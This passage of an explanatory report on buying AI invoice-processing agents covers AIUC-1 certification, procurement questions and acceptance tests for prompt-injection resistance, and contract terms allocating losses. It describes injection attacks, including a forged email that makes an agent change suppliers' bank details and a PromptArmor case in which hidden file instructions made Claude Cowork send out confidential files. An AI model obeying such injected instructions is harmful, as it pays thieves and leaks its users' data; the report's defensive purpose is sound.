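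The number of tests measures how much testing took place, so ElevenLabs' larger total does not show that its agents are safer than UiPath's. Voice agents also face different attacks from agents that read documents. The certificate covers products with very different risks, including those of Recraft (2025), an image-generation company that earned one in December 2025. An invoice agent that obeys a hidden instruction can pay a thief, which is more serious than the wrong picture an image generator might draw.

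### What a buyer can learn without the rate

AIUC-1 may discourage vendors from publishing a success rate. Under requirement B003, vendors should limit public disclosure of technical details, including performance metrics, to avoid helping attackers. Limiting disclosure makes sense for working attack texts and system configurations, but a success rate alone gives an attacker little help, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs.

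B003 concerns public disclosure, so the vendor can still share its results with a buyer under a confidentiality agreement. According to Sensiba, the applicant receives the audit report and the technical results, so a certified vendor cannot easily claim to have nothing to share.

If the vendor refuses, the manufacturer can still conclude from the certificate that somebody outside the vendor attacked the agent, that the vendor had a process for fixing the problems they found, and that an auditor saw evidence of the vendor's controls. The manufacturer cannot learn *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, from the certificate. Two agents with the same certificate could differ as much as the two models in the earlier estimate, whose expected yearly losses were $10,000 and $155,000.

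The certificate may be better evidence about *L*, the loss from each successful attack. An auditor can verify a payment cap by reading the configuration and attempting a payment above the cap. Because the cap is deterministic, the result should still hold after the vendor replaces the model, as long as nobody changes the cap. The manufacturer should therefore ask for the evidence on tool restrictions first, even if the vendor mostly advertises its thousands of adversarial tests.

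### Tests that age and scopes that shrink

A quarterly test can quickly go out of date, because the vendor could adopt a new model the day after it and attack methods keep improving. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are still much more frequent than an annual audit, and AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. The standard requires internal testing before the vendor deploys significant changes, but the vendor is checking its own work until the next outside test.

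AIUC's advice to financial institutions is stricter than a fixed schedule. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds change, or when the threats it faces change. If the institution can show that a change affected only some parts, only those parts need a new test. The manufacturer could apply the same rule, since it will know about some of these changes before AIUC does.

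Even on the day of the test, a certificate may not cover the agent as the buyer uses it. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data flows. Suppose the vendor submitted a version of the invoice agent that could only read supplier records, and the manufacturer then allowed it to edit them. The certificate would be genuine, but it would not cover the permission that made the theft possible.

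AIUC acknowledges that no certificate for a provider can prove that a customer has configured an agent safely. Its response proposes a definition of an agent and recommends that assessments cover the whole system, including its prompts, memory, permissions and human approval points. ElevenLabs likewise treats its customers' agents as separate products. It says agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and one customer needed four more weeks to certify an agent that answers property inquiries. A vendor that uses its platform's certificate to sell an untested agent therefore claims more than the certificate supports.

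### Who pays the assessor

The applicant chooses and pays its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman says it has no conflict of interest because it only assesses companies and does not advise them. That keeps it from auditing its own advice, but it could still want to keep a client. When UiPath announced the AIUC-1 audit, it mentioned that Schellman had also carried out its ISO 42001 certification.

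Most certification depends on fees from applicants, so schemes are better compared by how they control this conflict of interest. iTeh Standards (2025) lists impartiality and conflict-of-interest rules in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001. Outside organisations accredit those bodies, and the AICPA governs SOC 2, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. For prompt injection, AIUC's independence matters more than the auditor's, because AIUC runs the attack tests.

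AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants to meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC.

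The strength of that reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, describes AIUC as earning commissions from insurers without carrying the full underwriting risk. Some of those commissions depend on how the policies perform. In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns a fixed commission of $15,000 on a policy and another $5,000 if claims stay low. A $1 million claim would then cost the insurer up to $1 million but AIUC only $5,000 in commission. AIUC could also damage its reputation and lose business if insurers stopped trusting its tests, which may be a stronger incentive than the commission.

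Supporters of the model have a good precedent. As Trout and colleagues recount, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Several of the plan's authors, including its lead author, work for AIUC. The precedent supports the idea that insurers can benefit from strict testing, but the insurers behind that laboratory had to pay for the fires it failed to prevent. Attackers, unlike electrical faults, also study the test and look for a way around it.

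AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, warns that relying on only a few assessors or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If one set of tests misses an attack, every agent that passed those tests may be vulnerable to it.

Product makers also influence the standard, as UiPath did when it contributed to AIUC-1 before earning the certificate. Standards bodies often rely on industry experts, and UiPath presumably knows a good deal about how automation fails, but the arrangement gives a buyer another reason to read the test results. A buyer that can see which attacks succeeded has less need to trust the motives of whoever ran them. There seems to be no public case of a certified agent failing a later injection test, but so few results are published that such a failure could easily stay unknown.

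### How to read a certificate

The manufacturer should ask for the audit report and the latest quarterly results and compare them with the agent it intends to use, because the certificate itself is too short for this comparison.

| Check | What the manufacturer needs to find | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model and agent versions in the test, and the edition of the standard | The vendor has since changed the model |
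| Scope | The invoice agent by name, with its data sources | The report covers "the platform" or another product |
| Tools enabled | The same tools and permissions, including any ability to edit supplier records | The test agent could only read records |
| Date | The date of the latest attack test as well as the audit | The vendor can show only last year's certificate |
| Attack method | Indirect injection through email, false statements as well as commands, the attempt count, and whether attackers adapted | The report gives only a total number of tests |
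| Failures found | The number and severity of successful attacks, and what the vendor fixed | The report says "passed" without results |
| Retest rules | The changes that trigger a new test, and proof that testers repeated the attacks after repairs | The next test depends only on the calendar |

It is also worth checking for ISO 42001, as Zeltser recommends, because it covers the organisation that will have to respond when somebody finds a new attack, while AIUC-1 covers one agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists both certificates for ElevenLabs in its public registry.

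The manufacturer can still buy the agent if the test report has a gap. If the testers never gave the agent permission to edit supplier records, for example, the manufacturer can withhold that permission and rely on the rest of the results. If it needs the agent to edit those records, it should treat that ability as untested. Before allowing edits to the real records, it should have someone test the agent in a copy of the accounting system by sending it forged requests to change suppliers' bank details.

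## Writing injection requirements into a purchase

The manufacturer has the most influence over its vendor before signing the contract. No law entitles it to know the injection rate of an agent that is not high-risk, and a certificate probably won't include one. The manufacturer therefore has to write whatever it wants to know, test or forbid into the purchase terms. Governments' standard terms for buying software contain little wording on prompt injection that it could reuse.

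### What public buyers ask for

In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US federal agencies. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. PubKGroup's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes M-25-22 as guidance on identifying requirements, researching the market and preparing a solicitation. A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance with those principles in contracts for language models. The third memorandum concerns what a model tells its users rather than what a stranger can make it do, and none of the three appears to mention prompt injection.

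The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has gone further with a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that it covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting terms of service. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time.

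In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. Neither Zava nor Will reports that the clause mentions prompt injection or sets a maximum attack success rate. An agency could treat injection as one of the "other factors", but it would have to choose the test attacks and the pass mark itself.

The US standards agency NIST gave indirect prompt injection as an example of agent-specific risks in its request for information (Federal Register, 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count over 80 substantive replies. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), with comments due by December 18. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it does not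 set a pass mark.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its October guidance with NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. Its definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it is not guidance on prompt injection.

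An earlier technical post from the same centre, from January 2025, is more useful to a buyer. The centre's staff took a standard set of injection tests and wrote new attacks for the agent they were testing, which raised the highest success rate from 11% to 81%. The model they tested is long out of date, but the method is still good.

In British guidance, David C's post and the government's AI Playbook for departments both name prompt injection but set no limit. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, follow the AI Act's general wording on robustness and cybersecurity and leave the details to the parties.

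| Document | Names prompt injection? | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda, 2025 | Apparently not | Nothing about attacks |
| GSA clause, 2026 | No mention reported | Days of notice, and days to test a new model |
| NIST request for information, 2026 | Yes | Nothing, since it only asks for comments |
| NIST draft classification, 2026 | The 2025 edition does | Nothing, since it defines terms |
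| UK guidance, 2025 | Yes | Nothing |
| EU model clauses, 2025 | Apparently not | Whatever the parties write in |

A buyer can borrow testing rights and notice periods from these documents, but it has to write the injection requirement itself.

### Describing the job

The manufacturer should write a page on what the agent will do before it asks anyone about security. The agent will read purchase orders, supplier records and a shared inbox that any stranger can write to. It will match invoices and queue payments to accounts that staff have already verified. It will not edit bank details, create suppliers or send email outside the company.

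The page should also state how the agent will reach the accounting software. Models have resisted attacks much better when using structured commands than when clicking through screens. If the page doesn't specify the method, each vendor will answer for the one that suits it.

A narrow description of the agent's task also leads to a safer product. If the tender asks broadly for an agent that "manages supplier records", vendors will compete to offer the permission that made the theft possible.

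### Questions for the vendor

1. Which model and version runs the agent, and can any other model take over a request?
2. What can the agent read and change when we install it, and which of these permissions can we switch off?
3. How often did indirect injections succeed against this agent, with the safeguards we will get? Give the attack set, the date, and the rates for one attempt and for at least 15.
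4. Did the attacks include false statements, such as a forged approval of new bank details? Did the attackers revise them after each failure?
5. With the same safeguards on, what share of genuine invoices did the agent process correctly?
6. Which limits does ordinary code enforce outside the model, and on which system does that code run?
7. What do the logs record about each action, and can we export them?
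8. How much notice will we get before you change the model, and can we run both versions side by side?
9. May we attack the agent ourselves, before and after we buy it, without telling you when?

The fifth question is there because an agent that refuses every unusual email will have an excellent injection rate and be useless.

"We have not tested that" is an acceptable answer to some of these questions, because the manufacturer can then run the test itself or withhold the permission. The answers below are more worrying.

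| Vendor's answer | Why it is a warning sign |
|---|---|
| "Our product stops prompt injection" | David C advises buyers to look instead for vendors who understand how they *reduce* the risk |
| "We block known attack phrases" | An attacker can reword an attack in endless ways |
| A rate from the model provider's system card | It describes another product, perhaps with other safeguards |
| A number of tests, or a zero, without the number of failures or trials | The buyer cannot calculate a rate or its margin of error |
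| "We instruct the agent never to exceed the limit" | An injection can override an instruction |
| "Users should watch for suspicious behaviour" | Willison, whom VentureBeat quotes, thinks it unfair to ask this of people who are not programmers |
| "You can test our demonstration version" | The demonstration may lack the buyer's tools, data and settings |

### Three ways to write the requirement

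The simplest requirement is a maximum attack success rate on a public benchmark, for example "no more than 2% within 15 attempts". It costs the buyer almost nothing, lets it compare vendors before any of them has installed anything, and suits a small company that could not run a serious test. But a vendor can meet it by training on the published attacks, or by running the benchmark with stricter filters than the product ships with. If the requirement omits the attempt count, the vendor will report the result for one attempt. Buyers can therefore use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist, but it is a weak condition of acceptance.

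The buyer can instead set a maximum attack success rate in its own adaptive test, in which testers attack the configured agent and revise their attacks as they learn. This comes closest to what a determined criminal would do, and the vendor cannot train on attacks that nobody has written yet. VentureBeat recommends independent testing before any deployment, partly because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the tools that evaluated that model.

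Adaptive tests are expensive, and the results depend on the testers' skill, so two vendors' rates are comparable only if the same people spend the same time on each. A vendor can also pass without improving security, for example by recognising the test accounts and tightening the filters for them, blocking the testers after a few failures, or blocking only the exact wording of each successful email.

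Surprise tests help against the first two tricks. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA's June draft would have let the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks it had not disclosed to the contractor. A private buyer can ask for the same right. To counter the third, testers should check each repair with several new versions of the attack.

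The third form is a rule on outcomes that doesn't mention injection, such as "no payment above $1,000 without approval". The buyer can check it by attempting a payment of $1,001 without approval. The result should stay the same when the vendor changes the model or an attacker invents a new attack.

Vendors can just as easily satisfy a badly drafted outcome rule without preventing fraud. The agent could make 50 payments of $999, or change a supplier's account number and leave the clerk to make the payment. The approval screen could show only what the agent wrote, so that the clerk approves a forged account number.

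VentureBeat describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork that shows how a restriction can work as designed and still let confidential data out. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that the agent would read. The product restricted which internet addresses the agent could reach, but Anthropic's own API was on the permitted list, and the instructions made the agent send confidential files out through it.

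The manufacturer should make the outcome rule the main requirement, because the rule limits the loss and an ordinary accountant can verify it. The rule needs to cover daily totals, changes of bank details and what the approver sees. The manufacturer can use an adaptive test to find ways around the rule, and public benchmarks to help decide which vendors are worth testing.

### How many trials a pass mark needs

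If the buyer does set a maximum rate, the test has to be large enough to support it. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave an upper bound of 2.3% for 129 browser scenarios. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without a success, or about 4,700 if the testers allow one success.

So a buyer who requires a rate of at most 0.1% but accepts 300 trials without a failure has not enforced its requirement. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would pass that test more than half the time. The longer test, however, rejects many agents that meet the requirement.

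| True success rate | Chance of passing 300 attempts | Chance of passing 2,995 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.2% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 86% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

An agent with a rate of 0.05%, half what the contract allows, would fail the longer test more than three times out of four, so its vendor will refuse the term or raise its price.

The stricter limit may not be worth paying for. Suppose each attempt takes a tester ten minutes at $150 an hour, or $25. The 300-attempt test then costs $7,500 and the longer one about $75,000. With 100 single attacks a year and a $50,000 loss from each success, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% saves $45,000 a year. If a working approval step limits each loss to $1,000, the same improvement saves $900 a year. A buyer with a good outcome rule can therefore settle for 300 attempts.

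Software can generate thousands of attempts for much less, but many will be variations on the same idea, and the bound assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 20 tries at each of 15 scenarios. If tries at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test effectively has only 15 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 18%.

This problem is worse in adaptive tests because each attempt builds on the last, so only a tester's whole campaign against one scenario counts as an independent trial. Twenty campaigns without a successful attack put an upper bound of about 14% on the success rate. Proving a low rate would take more campaigns than most buyers could afford.

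However many trials a test runs, it can't measure resistance to new attacks, because a criminal may invent one the testers didn't try. In Anthropic's coding test, more trials with the weaker attacker would have measured its 2.68% success rate against Opus 5 more precisely, but would not have revealed the stronger attacker's 90.93% rate.

### An acceptance test for the invoice agent

The test should use the agent as the vendor will deliver it, connected to a copy of the accounting system with invented suppliers. GSA's clause similarly lets the government run its own benchmarks against the system as deployed and configured for its users, as Zava explains. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this.

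The manufacturer and the vendor should agree on the pass marks and on what counts as a successful attack before anyone runs the test. For this agent, successful attacks include queuing a payment to an unverified account, changing an amount, marking an unapproved invoice as approved, and revealing one supplier's data to another.

| Part | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Use the agent's own login, without the model, to edit bank details, exceed the payment limit, and split a large payment into small ones | The software refuses and logs every attempt |
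| Single emails | Send 300 different malicious emails and invoices, about half with hidden commands and half with false statements | No successful attack |
| Adaptive attack | Two outside testers spend five days trying to get a payment to their own account | Nobody gets past the limits, and the vendor fixes whatever else they find |
| Ordinary work | Process 500 genuine invoices, including awkward ones | The agent handles at least 98% correctly or passes them to a person |
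| Approvals | Send staff forged requests to confirm new bank details | Staff reject all of them |

The first part matters most and takes an afternoon. It tests the limits without the model, because they should hold even if an attacker controls everything the model does. A single failure in this part should stop the purchase until the vendor has fixed it, whereas one successful attack among the 300 emails is a reason to investigate.

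For the approvals part, the manufacturer would have to send staff 66 forged requests, and staff would have to reject all of them, to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 4.5%, the break-even point in the earlier estimate. The manufacturer should spread the forgeries over several months, since staff who receive 66 in a week will know it is a test.

The testers should also retrieve the log of one successful or nearly successful attack and check that it shows which email the agent read and what it did next. GSA's clause requires a summary of actions, sources and choices of model, available through a documented interface, but the summary only has to cover what the system records. Zava suggests pulling one such summary during the pilot to see what is missing.

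An agent that passes can start with a few suppliers. VentureBeat suggests that a company spend 30 days checking security claims against independent results before expanding what an agent does.

### Testing again when the model changes

The results apply to the version that the testers attacked. GSA's clause requires a contractor that replaces a model to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new versions during an overlap of at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report any material change that weakens guardrails, within seven days of identifying it. That report may arrive after the change, so the manufacturer should also ask for advance notice. GSA's June draft would have required 30 days' notice of planned changes.

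"Weakens guardrails" is also vague. The manufacturer could define it as any change after which the agent fails a part of the acceptance test that it passed before.

The vendor builds on another company's model, so it may not control when that model changes. GSA's clause therefore requires the contractor only to pass on the model provider's notice within five business days and to make best efforts to provide access to the successor. On September 30, Anthropic announced it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave developers 61 days. If the vendor takes a week to pass on such a notice and three weeks to adapt its agent, the manufacturer has about a month left for testing.

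A month is enough if the test already exists. Zava points out that a buyer without its own set of tests can only wait for the deadline. The manufacturer should keep its test emails and scoring rules in its own files, because testing services also shut down. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on the same day in November.

For the retest, the manufacturer could reuse half of the 300 emails and replace the rest. The reused emails show whether the new model handles any of them worse than the previous model did. New emails are necessary because the vendor has probably seen the original set by now and may have tuned its filters to it.

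If the new version fails, the manufacturer can stay on the old one until the provider retires it. After that, it can remove the permission that the attackers exploited or stop using the agent. The contract determines what the vendor owes the manufacturer in that case. Before signing, the manufacturer should also work out who would process its invoices for a month without the agent.

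## How contracts allocate injection losses

A company whose agent pays a thief usually has to rely on its contract to recover the money, because neither American nor European default rules reliably let it recover a purely financial loss from the agent's maker. The large model providers' standard terms leave almost all of that loss with the customer. A buyer can negotiate better terms, though probably more easily with a vendor that builds invoice agents than with OpenAI or Google.

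### What the standard terms provide

OpenAI's current agreement with business customers took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms. As ConductAtlas summarises it, a customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, and neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits.

A second document, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, covers the company's agents, which it calls dots. The customer decides what access and authority to give them and is responsible for what they do. The customer must also set limits, review the agents' actions, monitor its own accounts and report payment errors to its bank. ConductAtlas dates these duties to September 30, so many customers signed up before OpenAI wrote them.

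Google has had terms on agents since April 8, 2025, according to Google Cloud's change log. They make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding whether the agent suits the job, and for supervising it in production. Google Cloud also promises to defend customers against claims that generated output infringes intellectual property, and the covered products include Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for businesses. But that promise does not cover an agent's actions, which under the terms "are not Generated Output".

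The October 12, 2026 version of Google's main terms disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. ConductAtlas reports that this version also extended the customer's duty to defend Google to cover claims that arise when customers use agents in breach of Google's rules. Google caps its liability at 12 months' fees, and ConductAtlas quotes a separate limit of $5,000 for free services.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. They have no clause on AI agents. ConductAtlas gives June 17, 2025 as the effective date of the version it archived.

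| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Agreement of January 1, 2026; service terms of November 13, 2026 | June 17, 2025 | October 12, 2026 |
| Warranty about the service | It materially matches its documentation (May 2025 text) | None; the service comes "as is" | None, as far as the law allows |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
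| Claims by outsiders that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Responsibility for the agent's actions | Customer | Customer, for all account activity | Customer alone |

None of these clauses mentions prompt injection. They don't need to, because they assign the agent's actions to the customer whatever the cause.

Customers can recover even less when they use an agent in beta. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower, and ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI as accepting no liability for them. A manufacturer that pays $60,000 a year should therefore check whether the feature that queues its payments is still labeled beta.

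Surveys add little to the terms themselves. Two widely repeated figures are that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and that 17% of AI contracts promise that the product matches its documentation. People usually credit both to the contract-analysis firm TermScout, by way of Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025. The figures predate Google's first terms on agents, so they can't describe current agent contracts. ConductAtlas finds comparable liability clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, but those include the retailer Target and the telehealth company Teladoc.

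### A $400,000 theft

Suppose the manufacturer buys its invoice agent directly from OpenAI for $60,000 a year. An injected email makes the agent change six suppliers' bank details, and the clerk releases a $50,000 payment to each. The total loss is $400,000:

- $300,000 in stolen payments
- $40,000 to investigate the theft and check every supplier record
- $10,000 to notify suppliers whose bank details the agent also leaked
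- $50,000 in lost profit, because an unpaid supplier stops delivering parts

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement has the fullest public wording. Its exceptions to the liability cap are the same as those in the 2026 version, which ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes.

To recover anything, the manufacturer has to show that OpenAI broke a promise. The main candidate is the warranty that the service materially matches its documentation. OpenAI is unlikely to have written there that the agent resists every injection, since it publicly doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. The manufacturer would have a better case if the documentation described a confirmation step before any change of bank details and the agent skipped it.

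OpenAI could also attribute the loss to the forged email. The agreement excludes responsibility for customer and third-party content, including any security failures it causes. The email was third-party content when it arrived, and it probably became customer content when the agent submitted it to the model. The manufacturer would reply that the email was harmless until OpenAI's product acted on it. The wording favours OpenAI, except perhaps where a documented safeguard failed.

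If the manufacturer proves a breach, the parties will next dispute which losses are direct. Direct damage is the ordinary result of a breach, while indirect damage depends on the customer's particular circumstances. In Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies (2016), hackers broke into a marketing company that held a customer's email list. A federal appeals court treated the list's lost value as indirect, so the contract barred the claim. The manufacturer has a stronger claim for the misdirected payment, because the agent's job is to queue payments and sending one to the wrong account is the most ordinary way for it to fail. The costs of the investigation and the notices are probably direct too, but the lost profit is not.

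The manufacturer might instead call the incident a data breach. If OpenAI breaches its security measures or its duty of confidentiality, the exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, but the cap still does. The argument is also weak on the facts, because the email came through an inbox that the manufacturer had told the agent to read, and the attacker never broke into OpenAI's systems.

| What the manufacturer proves | OpenAI pays | The manufacturer bears |
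|---|---|---|
| No breach | $0 | $400,000 |
| A breach, with the stolen payments indirect | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| A breach, with the stolen payments direct | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| A breach of OpenAI's security measures | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Gross negligence | Up to $400,000 | The rest |

Lawyers could dispute whether the stolen payments are direct damages, but under this cap the answer changes the recovery by at most $10,000. Gross negligence matters far more because it removes both limits. An attack success rate above zero would hardly prove gross negligence, since every competitor's agent has one too. The case would be stronger if OpenAI had known about a working exploit and left it unrepaired for three months.

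The cap depends on the fees the customer has already paid. If the theft happens two months into a contract with monthly billing, the cap is $10,000. A buyer can fix this by asking for a cap based on the full first year's fees.

OpenAI and Anthropic send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Even if many customers bring claims, there may be few public rulings on how these clauses apply to prompt injection.

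### When the vendor builds on another company's model

In the original case, the manufacturer buys the agent from a vendor that builds on another company's model, so the model provider's customer is the vendor. The same standard terms apply to the vendor.

Suppose the vendor has 200 customers like the manufacturer and pays Anthropic $1,000 a month for each. Its fees come to $2.4 million a year, so Anthropic's liability cap is well above the $400,000 loss. But the vendor has little basis for a claim, because Anthropic gives no warranty about how its model behaves. Any promise the vendor makes to the manufacturer about injection therefore depends on the vendor's own money or insurance.

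The vendor may even have to protect the model provider. Anthropic's terms let it require a customer to defend it against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. The forged email was an input, so if an unpaid supplier sued Anthropic, the vendor might have to pay for the defence and any judgment, and the cap doesn't apply to that duty. OpenAI's May 2025 terms impose a similar duty for claims related to applications that customers build on its models.

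A manufacturer should ask to see these upstream terms before relying on a vendor's generous promises, because a small vendor with unlimited duties to its model provider may have no money left to pay its customers after a large attack.

### Clauses worth negotiating

The buyer should settle which document prevails before negotiating anything else. OpenAI's service terms override the customer's agreement where the two conflict, and Anthropic's do the same for particular services. Online terms that make the customer responsible for the agent's actions could therefore override a negotiated promise about unauthorised payments. The negotiated contract should state that it overrides all online terms, including later versions.

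A vendor can tie a warranty to a test, but no sensible vendor will promise that injections will succeed less than 1% of the time in use, because it can't control what attackers invent. Such a promise would also be of limited use to the manufacturer buying the agent. If the true rate is 0.5% and the agent faces 100 attacks in a year, the chance of at least one success is about 39%, so the manufacturer could lose $400,000 even though the vendor kept its promise.

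Two separate warranties work better than one. In the first, the vendor can state as a fact that a named version, running with the safeguards the buyer will get, passed the agreed acceptance test on a given date, and promise that later versions will pass before release. In the second, it can promise that its software will refuse any payment to an unverified account. A single payment to such an account proves a breach of the second warranty without any statistics. Repair followed by a refund is a reasonable remedy for a breach of the first. For a breach of the second, the buyer needs damages, because repairing the software doesn't return stolen money.

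OpenAI's May 2025 terms require it to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. This clause might never apply to a new model that is easier to hijack, because the model could still be better at every ordinary task. Five days is also too short to repeat an acceptance test.

Vendors can fairly object that test results vary by chance. If the old model failed 2 of 300 attacks and the new one fails 4, the difference means little. The contract could therefore require the vendor to send the results with every change of model, but let the buyer stay on the old version or leave with a refund only if failures exceed a number agreed in advance.

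**A higher cap for security failures.** Suppose the manufacturer negotiates a cap of five times its yearly fees, or $300,000. The clause has to define a security failure to include instructions or false statements in content the agent reads, because a definition that requires unauthorised access to the vendor's systems would not cover the theft. The contract should also list stolen payments as direct damage. With both terms, the manufacturer recovers $300,000 of its $400,000 loss. If a court treats the stolen payments as indirect damage, the manufacturer recovers only $50,000, however high the cap is.

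The vendor's objection is serious, because one attack could work on all 200 customers. At $300,000 each, the vendor would owe $60 million on yearly revenue of $12 million. A shared limit for losses from a single attack would make the promise affordable, but it could leave customers with less than the ordinary cap of $60,000. For example, a $10 million limit split equally among 200 customers would pay each only $50,000. The contract should therefore guarantee that the shared limit never reduces a customer's recovery below the ordinary cap.

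**An indemnity for unauthorised actions** must cover the manufacturer's own losses as well as claims against it. An ordinary indemnity covers claims by outsiders, so it fits this theft badly. The manufacturer's main loss is its own money, and the suppliers are only asking for payment of invoices it already owed.

Vendors will object that they can't insure every choice a customer makes, which is fair if "unauthorised" covers anything the customer later regrets. A workable definition covers only actions that the agreed list of permissions forbids or that skip a required approval. Under this definition, the indemnity wouldn't cover a malicious edit to bank details if the manufacturer had allowed the agent to edit them, so the buyer has another reason to keep the list short.

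Vendors may also copy a condition from the model providers' intellectual property indemnities. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature. Under such a condition, a vendor in an injection case could always find some optional feature that the customer had not used, so the contract should name the features that the customer must keep on.

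The manufacturer may not learn of a theft until a supplier complains, perhaps 60 days after the invoice, so it should ask the vendor to keep logs for a year. It should also ask the vendor to preserve everything relevant once either side reports an incident, and to hand over copies within a week. The logs should include the email, the model version, the safeguard settings, every tool call and what the approver saw.

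Storing logs costs money, and the logs can contain personal data or reveal how the vendor's filters work. The vendor can address these concerns by storing the logs in the customer's own account and showing filter details only to an independent expert. Google commits not to keep prompts outside the customer's account for longer than necessary without permission, so a customer that wants them as evidence must arrange to keep them. Buyers should also export the logs before they cancel a contract, because a vendor may delete them soon afterward. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of termination.

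Anthropic can suspend its service if the service is attacked or at risk, and owes nothing for the customer's resulting losses. The customer can stop using an agent at any time but may have to keep paying. For example, OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable, and customers can't normally cancel a minimum commitment.

If the manufacturer reasonably suspects an injection, it should be able to stop the agent without paying the $5,000 monthly fee while the agent is idle. A vendor will worry that customers will invent suspicions to escape a contract they no longer want. The parties could agree that fees continue for the first ten days of a stoppage, and that the vendor refunds them if the investigation finds that one of its safeguards failed.

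### Dividing the loss by who controlled the safeguard

Several of these compromises depend on whose safeguard failed. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends allocating losses according to who controlled the conduct that caused them. The article covers work that a vendor produces with AI, such as software code or a financial model, but the principle suits agents at least as well because the parties can list an agent's safeguards in advance.

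| What failed in the invoice case | Who controlled it | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor shipped the agent with its injection filter off | Vendor | Vendor, up to the higher cap |
| The approval screen showed an account number that the agent had copied from the email | Vendor | Vendor, up to the higher cap |
| The vendor installed a new model without repeating the test | Vendor | Vendor, up to the higher cap |
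| The manufacturer turned off the payment limit | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| The second employee confirmed new bank details without phoning the supplier | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Every safeguard worked as agreed, but a new attack succeeded | Neither | Both, in shares they agreed beforehand |

Morgan Lewis would also exclude the vendor's liability where the customer failed to perform an agreed safeguard, such as human review. This exclusion could defeat almost every injection claim, because a person is often involved before a payment goes through, and the vendor can usually argue that this person should have noticed the fraud. The exclusion should apply only if a proper review would have revealed the fraud. It should not apply, for example, when a clerk carefully checks a screen that displays the forged account number.

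Two safeguards often fail together. Suppose the filter was off by default and the second employee also skipped the phone call. If the contract splits the loss equally in that case, each side bears $200,000, which is within the vendor's higher cap. Without such a term, each side will blame the other's failure for the loss. Neither can prove much without the logs, so the contract could also presume that a safeguard failed if the party that controlled it can't produce its records.

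### What disclosing the rate does to the bargain

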